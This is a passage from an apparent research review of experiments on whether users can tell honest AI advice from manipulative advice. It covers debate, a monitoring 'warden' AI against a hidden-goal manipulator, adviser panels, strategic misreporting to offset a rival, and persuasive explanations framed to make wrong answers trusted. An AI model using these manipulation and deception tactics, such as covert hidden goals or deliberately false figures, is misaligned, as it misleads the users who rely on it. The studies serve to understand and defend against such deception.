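How sure people were beforehand explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were in doubt and found no average advantage for true advice, as Jones and colleagues did among unsure people. The quiz and fund experiments mixed people who knew with people who were guessing, so one can read their results either way.

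Being able to check an answer offers users little protection if they have no particular reason to doubt the adviser. The investors could have found the better company with two multiplications, yet two-thirds of them chose the worse one when the chatbot promoted it. They would have had to know which calculation to do, and following the chatbot's advice let them skip it. The quiz takers who resisted Claude could rely on something they already knew, which took no effort.

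How well false advice persuades may also depend on the subject. Believers have spent decades collecting suggestive details about famous conspiracies, so an AI arguing for one can draw on a lot of material, much of it accurate, while an AI defending a false trivia answer has no such material. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the subject while holding people's confidence constant.

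Trusting AI doesn't help people tell true advice from false. Across the four conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction it argued. Those who used AI often shifted less, even when it argued for something true. They may have learned to be sceptical, or sceptical people may find more uses for AI.

### What a rival could change

Like the experiments on track records, these don't show which of two opposing advisers would win if they could answer each other. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments come closest to such a contest, and the results heavily favoured the truth. But the second AI had advantages that no commercial rival would have. It had read the first AI's instructions and the whole conversation, it spoke last and went unanswered, and the researchers had already warned participants about the first AI. Users would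 have no such warning if two commercial chatbots accused each other of making things up.

Making many claims could help or hurt an adviser that faces a rival. Standard GPT-4o made about 13 substantive checkable claims per conversation when it promoted a theory, and roughly three were false. A rival would have to find those three and explain what was wrong with them while new claims kept arriving, and the user would have to follow it all. But one plainly invented source might be enough to discredit the rest. Under the accuracy rule, the same model averaged fewer than one false claim per conversation. A rival would then often have no false claim to expose, and could only supply the context that the first adviser had left out and hope that the user saw why it mattered.

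## Experiments with two or more advisers who disagree

No published experiment appears to have let users choose between an honest AI adviser and a less honest but more persuasive one. In several that come close, researchers have given people a second AI that warns about the first, made two equally skilled AIs argue for opposite answers, set an AI against human experts, or shown people panels of AIs that agreed or split. These experiments mostly lack a difference in persuasiveness between an honest side and a dishonest one.

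### A second AI that warns about the first

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came nearest to testing competing advisers. In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, which of two strategies to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation in real time and could send them private warnings.

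The decision matched the manipulative AI's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden, an honest AI, more than halved the manipulator's success rate despite being the less capable model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, watching Gemini 3 Flash). The success rate fell most for the investment decision, by 45 percentage points, and least for the hiring decision, by 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

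A commercial rival would have a harder job than the warden. The manipulator never saw the warden's warnings and so could not answer them, and the warden only had to cast doubt on another adviser's case without defending an answer of its own. In a market, the manipulative chatbot could also issue warnings about the honest one. The warden's occasional false alarms give some idea of the effect. When the first AI was honest, adding the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, the warden wrongly flagged ordinary talk about the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it described an honest AI's interest in the best expected return as possibly manipulative, and some users who were already worried about losses became more worried.

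A false warning can therefore still sway users. If every decision matters equally, a warden with these success rates helps users on balance only when more than about a fifth of their conversations are manipulative, because it prevents a bad decision in 35 of every 100 manipulative conversations and causes one in about nine of every 100 others. These false alarms were accidental, and nobody has tested a warden that tries to discredit an honest adviser.

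### Debates between equally skilled advisers

Someone with two chatbots that contradict each other is in much the same position as the judge in a debate. Early tests of debate were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for rival answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Neither format helped people answer the questions.

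Results improved when the debaters had read a story that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who heard no debate.

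Debaters in these experiments could back their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the story, which helped the honest side. The man with the bad back has no such help when two chatbots cite the same guideline. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently do better than letting an AI judge answer the question directly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested disputed claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions, and found that debate again produced better verdicts than consultancy.

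Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest of these experiments on people's existing beliefs, with 507 participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants held a mistaken belief about the general topic.

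A debate over what the United States did about supersonic aircraft in the 1970s shows how plausible the false side could be. The debater with the true statement argued that a ban on supersonic flights over American territory had kept Concorde off profitable routes. Its opponent argued that the government had only paid for research, which found supersonic airliners unworkable, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde will know this is false, but someone who doesn't has to decide which debater is making up the history.

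| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right afterwards | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

Debate improved people's accuracy, but consultancy did not. The two rows on changed answers suggest that hearing an opponent helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of right answers. A lone consultant and a pair of debaters corrected about the same share of people, but 18 of the 41 people who started out right in the consultancy group changed their minds, compared with 4 of the 38 in the debate group. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, despite not improving accuracy.

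The evidence is weaker than the headline result makes it look. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. A score of 57.6% is also modest for choosing between two statements, and well below the roughly 73% a user needed in the earlier 100-question example to do better than always following the honest adviser.

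The average combines two groups with very different results. Participants who began with a true belief about the topic went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Those who began with a false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%, a big improvement but still worse than a coin toss. Participants who were more confident after the debate were somewhat more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled participants from several versions of the experiment, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident.

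Combining several people's verdicts also helped. Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards made people more confident but not more accurate.

In another version, 105 participants read a debate and then joined a chat with two different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the statements. The researchers did not tell participants what they were talking to. Accuracy did not change reliably (54.3% before the chat and 57.1% after), but average confidence rose from 71 to 76. The setup resembles a user going back to two chatbots for another round of argument, and the result gives little reason to expect the extra round to settle the question.

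Asking a third AI to judge between the two may not help either. Most commercial models answered about 85% or more of the questions correctly without the debate, and reading it had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

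Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate, with each judge instructed to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. False positions may have been more persuasive, or the models may have held false beliefs more firmly because they were instructed to hold them. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and it did not appear among the human participants, whose discussions changed about as many answers for the better as for the worse.

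### When only one side becomes more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate as a result. However, the researchers had improved both debaters, and rival chatbots may not improve at the same rate, so the result doesn't show that persuasive advisers are harmless whenever users hear both sides.

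Suppose an honest debater wins 60% of its contests against an equally skilled liar, which is odds of 3 to 2. Now give the liar some extra skill, enough to win 70% of contests in which neither side has the truth to help it, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two advantages combine as they do in the rating systems used for chess players, the honest debater's odds become

3/2 × 3/7 = 9/14

and it wins only 39% of the time. If both debaters get the extra skill, the second fraction disappears from the calculation and the honest one wins 60% again.

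Khan's judges did better than this simple model predicts. Their accuracy rose, so the extra skill must have helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. A skilled debater is better at finding the passage in the story that settles the question, and usually only the honest side has such a passage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports a similar result. When the debaters were more skilled, judges did better after debates and worse after consultancies. A consultancy is the extreme case of one-sided improvement, because the persuader has no opponent.

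Even when both debaters improve together, they can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened when researchers trained debaters to win over a weaker AI judge, although the judge also became more accurate on mathematical problems.

The rules of debate also hold back a persuasive liar by limiting length. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuade people largely by making many checkable claims, and a debater can't make very many within a 100-word limit, which commercial chatbots don't have.

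On questions of opinion, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive to AI judges when they argued for positions they believed. If human judges respond in the same way, an honest adviser may still have an advantage over one that argues against its own beliefs. A sincerely mistaken model would have the same advantage, because it comes from sincerity.

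A speaker can also win over an audience without having the most logical arguments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected 192 debates on British politics between 22 speakers, made up of 13 people and nine versions of language models. It ranked the speakers twice, once from 9,702 comparisons made by ordinary readers and once by a formal method that scores the logic of the exchange. The nine AI versions took the top places in the readers' ranking but dropped substantially in the logical one. Political questions seldom have a correct answer, so this doesn't show that readers were misled about any facts. But the difference between the two rankings counts against Goldman's suggestion that a novice can recognise the better expert by watching who does better in a debate.

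### An AI that answers the experts

People often get advice from a professional and then ask a chatbot about it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) simulated this with 407 British participants, who decided whether to approve the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. They made a first decision after reading an assessment by experts, who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The arguments on both sides were opinions, written so that neither side was correct.

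After talking to the AI, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it.

The researchers also varied the assistant's manner while keeping its arguments the same. Some participants got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis, and some got one that explained things in terms of their own job or hobbies. The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences in manner had no detectable effect on whether people approved the budget. Warmth and tailoring might therefore sway the man with the bad back less than chatbot companies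 expect, although he has more at stake than participants who were deciding about an imaginary flood.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. Their design can't establish this, because the experts had only one written statement, while the AI always spoke second, held a conversation, and got no reply. Carro and colleagues had earlier found that judges may favour the second speaker when debaters take turns. To measure how much of the AI's influence came from speaking last, a study could have the AI make its case first and a human expert then answer questions about it. Still, if users usually consult chatbots after their doctors, chatbots will usually speak last in practice too.

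### Panels that agree or split

With more than two advisers, a user can count votes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people and three prediction tasks. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Participants answered each case once, saw predictions and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Every adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but not all on the same ones.

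Participants gave more correct final answers with three advisers than with one when predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not when predicting reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three. The table shows how often participants gave up their own answer when the majority of advisers disagreed with it. The last column gives the probability that the majority is right, assuming that advisers make errors independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand.

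| Advisers' votes | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating | Majority right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% | 70% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 70% |
| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% | 93% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 93% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 99% |

In the first three rows, the votes are equally strong evidence, because each dissenter cancels out one member of the majority and leaves a lead of one. But participants followed a single adviser more readily than a majority of two to one, and a majority of two to one more readily than three to two. They also gave less weight to four votes to one than to three to none, although both are leads of three. When people can see advisers disagreeing, they seem to discount the advice more than the disagreement justifies.

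Participants may have had a reason to do so, because the advisers had all learned from the same data and probably found the same cases hard. A split vote was therefore a sign of a hard case, on which the majority would be right less than 70% of the time. For the same reason, a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than the last column suggests. Participants were no more accurate after seeing a three-to-two split than before, and their confidence dropped in two of the three tasks.

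Participants usually abandoned a correct first answer when all three advisers were wrong. In the income task, they kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them. The figures for reoffending were 42% and 75%, and for dating 32% and 65%. One honest adviser can thus do a lot to help people keep a correct answer, even if it persuades nobody to adopt a new one. This fits the debates run by Carro and colleagues, in which an opponent mainly kept people from abandoning a correct answer.

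A dishonest company could also exploit users' trust in agreement by selling one model under several brand names, so that users who compared them would find that they all agreed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that people tend to be swayed by this kind of agreement. Its 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Although agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct, participants who could see it followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong.

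Seeing the two assessments disagree made no difference in the car-buying experiment, whereas disagreement reduced reliance a good deal in Tsuchiya and Baba's. The car buyers still had a single overall recommendation to follow, which may have led them to think the disagreement had already been resolved. A user whose two separate chatbots disagree has neither an overall recommendation nor a majority to follow. Tsuchiya and Baba used only odd numbers of advisers, so they never tested an even split. If the trend in their table continues, such a user will mostly keep his original opinion.

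Tsuchiya and Baba also gave the advisers on some three-member panels human names, faces and a chatty tone. Participants were no more accurate, and their reliance on the advisers did not change. But every adviser on a panel got the same treatment, so no participant had to choose between a human-seeming adviser and a plain one.

### Advisers who allow for each other

When the answer is a number, a user can choose a figure between the advisers' answers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast figures for a city's services with advice from up to two AI sources. Participants who heard from both gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

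This creates a problem for an adviser that can predict its rival's recommendation. Suppose the right figure and the user's first guess are both 100, and a rival AI recommends 130. If the user gives all three numbers equal weight and the adviser honestly recommends 100, her final estimate will be 110. To bring it down to 100, the adviser has to deliberately give a wrong figure, 70. If it can't predict whether she will consult the rival, it has to compromise, and Liu and Sinchaisri derive the recommendation that minimises the expected squared error. With an even chance that she consults the rival, that recommendation is about 91, which makes her final estimate 95 if she doesn't and 107 if she does.

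The adviser should exaggerate most when the user trusts the rival a moderate amount, because a user who barely trusts the rival needs little correction and one who trusts it a great deal would ignore any correction. In their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri tested a crude version of this strategy, in which the adviser's recommendation was off by as much as the other AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants' final forecasts were more accurate on average than when the adviser gave its plain recommendation.

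So competition can push even a well-meaning adviser away from honesty, and the user may be better off for it, at least in the short run. The strategy would be risky for a chatbot, though. A user who stopped averaging the advisers' answers and took the chatbot at its word would get the wrong figure, and a user who discovered the dishonesty would have good reason to trust the chatbot less. The strategy also requires answers that can be averaged, and the man's decision about the painkiller is a yes-or-no choice.

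### Choosing whom to ask

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* let participants choose between advisers, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers decided whose advice people saw. Its 121 participants, from Britain and the United States, filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas and said which adviser they would rather ask. One adviser recommended what the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite, for example by telling someone devoted to family to take a promotion because the money would help to look after the children.

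People most often chose the third adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it in 40% of cases, 8.3 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10.1 points more than the one that matched only their decision. If users simply wanted agreement, they should have favored the adviser that agreed with them on both. Perhaps they wanted to hear the case against their own inclination from an adviser that shared their values. The questionnaire may also have misjudged what some of them wanted to do, so that the "opposite" recommendation was the one they already preferred.

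The preference did not carry over to new tasks. When participants considered which adviser they would use to get advice, draft a message, or act for them, their choices shifted by 12.9 points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that matched them fully, and no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for getting advice to 38% for having it act for them. The dilemmas had no correct answers and none of the advisers was dishonest, so the results show what people like in an adviser but provide little evidence about whether they can spot a bad one.

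Experiments with human advisers have come closer to a real market. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied people who earned money by guessing strangers' weights from photographs and could buy advice from one of several other participants. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. More confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers claimed greater certainty as the rounds went on. This escalation did not occur when there was only one adviser, whose advice buyers could take or leave. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but an adviser's confidence influenced them more than a bad record did.

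In this experiment, competition made the advisers less honest about their uncertainty, and this didn't require any intent to deceive. Buyers had little besides the advisers' confidence to go by. People who read two chatbots' answers before deciding can at least compare their reasons, but those who use only one must choose it before seeing most of its answers, which leaves them in much the same position as the buyers.

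## Experiments on whether explanations help users judge advice

Someone choosing between two chatbots' answers can compare their reasons as well as their tone. This helps only if the reasons for a right answer look different from the reasons for a wrong one. Researchers have mostly tested this with a single AI adviser, varying whether and how it explains its advice. The most useful experiments measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, because an explanation that increases both is persuasive but doesn't help people tell right advice from wrong.

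### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an AI recommends that a bank turn down a loan application. It might explain this by showing which inputs mattered. A common method, SHAP, gives each input a share of the result, known as its Shapley value. Say the system estimates the applicant's chance of repaying at 80% with no information about her, 50% with only her credit history, 70% with only her income, and 30% with both. Her credit history lowers the estimate by 30 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added after her income, so its share is the average, 35 points. The same calculation gives her income 15 points, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 50.

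The AI could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the bank what would change the answer, such as that it would approve the loan if the applicant asked for £8,000 rather than £10,000. It could also write a rationale in prose, arguing that the loan is large for her income and that she has missed payments before. Or it could hold a dialogue about how it works, so that a loan officer could ask how income affects its recommendations in general and then what it would recommend if she earned more. Chatbots mostly give written rationales, but users can ask for more explanation.

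### Faithful and plausible explanations

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three ways an explanation can be good, which don't always go together. A faithful explanation reflects how the system actually reached its answer. A plausible one seems coherent and understandable to people. A useful one helps them do something, such as make more accurate decisions. If a bank's AI rejected an applicant because of her postcode but cited her income as the reason, its explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

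A dishonest adviser can easily supply a plausible explanation, because plausibility depends only on what the reader sees. A language model can write a coherent case for whichever answer its owner wants, and the reader can't compare that case with the computation behind it. For example, a chatbot trained to favour its owner's painkiller would justify its recommendation with claims about kidney health and leave out the owner's interest in sales. An honest system's explanation can also misrepresent how it reached its answer, since every explanation simplifies a very complicated calculation.

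Even a faithful explanation reveals a mistake only to users who can recognise it. An unfaithful explanation can still help if it contains facts the user can check, such as the sentence in the guideline that settles whether the man with the bad back can take the painkiller. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to use the same adviser again, because the real reason for one answer is a better guide to later answers.

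### Following right and wrong advice more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive rationales lead to worse decisions. They gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. One group got no rationale, and three others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Participants learned the correct answer after each question.

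The rationales made no detectable difference to accuracy. They increased reliance, but not as the researchers had predicted. Reliance was highest with neutral wording, the only version that raised it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. It was lower with the extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. An exploratory analysis suggested that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

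Unchanged accuracy is what one would expect if people had simply become more willing to follow the AI. On two-option questions where the AI is right 70% of the time, a user's accuracy changes by

0.7a − 0.3b

where a is the change in how often she follows right predictions and b the change in how often she follows wrong ones. If both rise by 5 points, she gains only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same increase would cost her a point. So when explanations raise reliance indiscriminately, whether the user benefits depends on how good the adviser already was.

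He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, found larger effects with more elaborate explanations. Their 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A control group got no explanations. Another group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot, which also steered one of the groups to re-examine the features they had relied on in their own judgments. The researchers added a fifth group, outside their original plan, that could ask a GPT-4 chatbot any question.

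| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Scripted chatbot that steered users | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Switched when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
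| Average time taken, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Only the plain scripted chatbot made people significantly more likely to switch when the AI was right, and the differences in final accuracy were not significant. Users of the GPT-4 chatbot were the most likely to give up right answers, and they also understood least well which features the system weighed most heavily. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something because they have just had it explained.

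Laziness can't be the whole reason, since the people who spent longest with the explanations were misled most, but many users do skim. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out. To test attention, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. These participants had little reason to read on because the AI had agreed with their first answer. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

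When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so their switching was only weakly related to whether the AI was right. All three explanation formats showed which facts about the student had mattered. Highlighting those facts in the data table had no significant effect on switching, but a bar chart raised the odds of switching about fivefold, and a written description raised them more than sixfold.

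Written descriptions did little to help people without experience of AI tell good advice from bad. These participants switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 51% and 37% for people with experience. The estimates are rough, and the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different model giving the advice, so format may not account for the whole difference. But if prose is this much more convincing than a highlighted table, then chatbots, which explain their answers in prose, are using the format that most sways inexperienced users.

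### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles that involved picking the missing panel of a visual pattern. Students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer.

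| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, with no rise in confidence. The explanation that followed raised their confidence but not their accuracy. This would give a company a reason to add explanations even if they never improved a decision, because its customers would feel surer of their choices. The experiment had only 27 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A second experiment, with 100 students, also found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. In that experiment, students who read written rationales followed 84% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the probability that the AI gave each option corrected 38%, though the differences between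 groups fell just short of significance.

Explanations may help and harm the same person at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants received advice from an AI that the researchers had made wrong half the time. About half of them saw SHAP explanations, and nobody learned the correct answers. Afterwards, participants rated how well they could see how the AI reached its recommendations, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the decisions.

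Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. The researchers then estimated how this perceived transparency related to one kind of mistake, abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such mistakes (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also considered the AI more competent (0.796) and more responsible for the outcome (0.664), and both beliefs went with more mistakes (0.265 and 0.327). The effect through these two beliefs is

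0.796 × 0.265 + 0.664 × 0.327 ≈ 0.428

and adding the direct effect of −0.255 leaves 0.173. Overall, then, people who felt they understood the AI were more often misled by it. They also corrected their own mistakes more often, by almost the same amount (0.174), which fits the general rise in reliance in the other experiments.

The causal chain is less certain than the arithmetic because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed a lot of its advice may have called it competent to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people. The idea that users hand over responsibility along with the decision still deserves a direct test, because it implies that an adviser could increase reliance by seeming accountable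 as well as by seeming right.

### Wrong answers with expert-sounding explanations

The AIs in these experiments were not trying to mislead anyone. Fan and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker writes the explanation. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and their explanations combined different kinds of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The researchers define a trust miscalibration gap as

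ΔT = average trust in wrong answers framed persuasively − average trust in right answers explained normally

A strongly negative gap means that people noticed the errors, while a gap near zero means that they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones.

Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. In those cases, right answers scored 4.59 and wrong ones 4.53, a difference of 0.06 points. When participants relied on their own knowledge, right answers scored 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47, a difference of 1.29. The near-equality that Fan and colleagues emphasise therefore applies to ratings based on the explanation. Across all ratings, right answers scored nearly 0.4 points higher than wrong ones.

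Participants trusted wrong answers less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76) and in business. In mathematics, history and law, they trusted wrong answers less, by about a point or more. The man's question about his painkiller is hard, medical and beyond his own knowledge, which are the three conditions in which explanations misled people most.

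The most successful framing combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and it earned wrong answers 0.91 points more trust than right ones. With 126 possible framings, luck probably contributed to its top rank, but the top five all had a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy did worse in most subjects, although four of the top ten framings used one or the other. The results for neutral wording in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues fit this pattern, as does the finding that a plain assistant did most to undermine confidence in the flood-barrier experts. Users who watch for pushy or ingratiating language would miss the explanations most likely to deceive them.

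These ratings measure trust more than decisions. Participants did not have to answer the questions themselves and lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer, and the people who classified mushrooms showed how far stated trust can differ from behaviour. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy, so they were testing well-made deceptions. The experiments on deceptive explanations of news headlines give better evidence that false explanations can change beliefs as well as ratings.

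### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these tests used explanations that nobody could check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

 The account in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) is one of costs and benefits, and a simple inequality captures it. Let c be the cost of checking in time and effort, p the chance the user sees of the advice being wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on it. Checking pays when

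c < p × d × L

Suppose a mistake would cost a user £50, she thinks one answer in five is wrong, and a check would catch three errors in four. She should check if she values the effort at less than £7.50. An explanation that points to the decisive fact makes checking easier and more likely to catch an error. But one that merely sounds expert makes her think an error is less likely. If it convinces her that only one answer in 20 is wrong, she should check only if she values the effort at less than about £1.90. The same explanation can have both effects, so it can make her more or less likely to check overall.

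Explanations helped users most in Cohen and colleagues' third experiment. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right on six of them.

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
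| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this experiment, the language model's explanations helped students respond better to both right and wrong advice. Only the students who read the explanations scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%, and even they missed more than half of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, where readers have to translate words back into shapes. It may matter as much that everything needed to check an LSAT answer is on the page, whereas no explanation can show from a profile whether a particular pupil passed or a borrower repaid. The experiments with loans, incomes and dropouts therefore gave explanations little chance to expose an error. But each LSAT group had only 20 students, and the model's wrong explanations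 came from attempts to answer correctly. Students might have found fewer flaws in explanations designed to hide them.

Giving users the evidence itself also makes advice easier to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict one click away. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who also got a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

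Users can thus rely on a summary instead of doing the check it was meant to support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who got a language model's explanation trusted and relied on the AI more than people who had only the source document. Outside such experiments, the evidence is usually harder to reach. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which participants given links to sources opened any of them only 22–28% of the time.

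Better models won't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, devised a score for how well a model's justifications let readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. The score is the plain average of readers' accuracy in the four groups once they have seen the justification:

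v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A reader who accepts every answer judges all of the model's correct answers correctly but none of its wrong ones, and so scores 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy.

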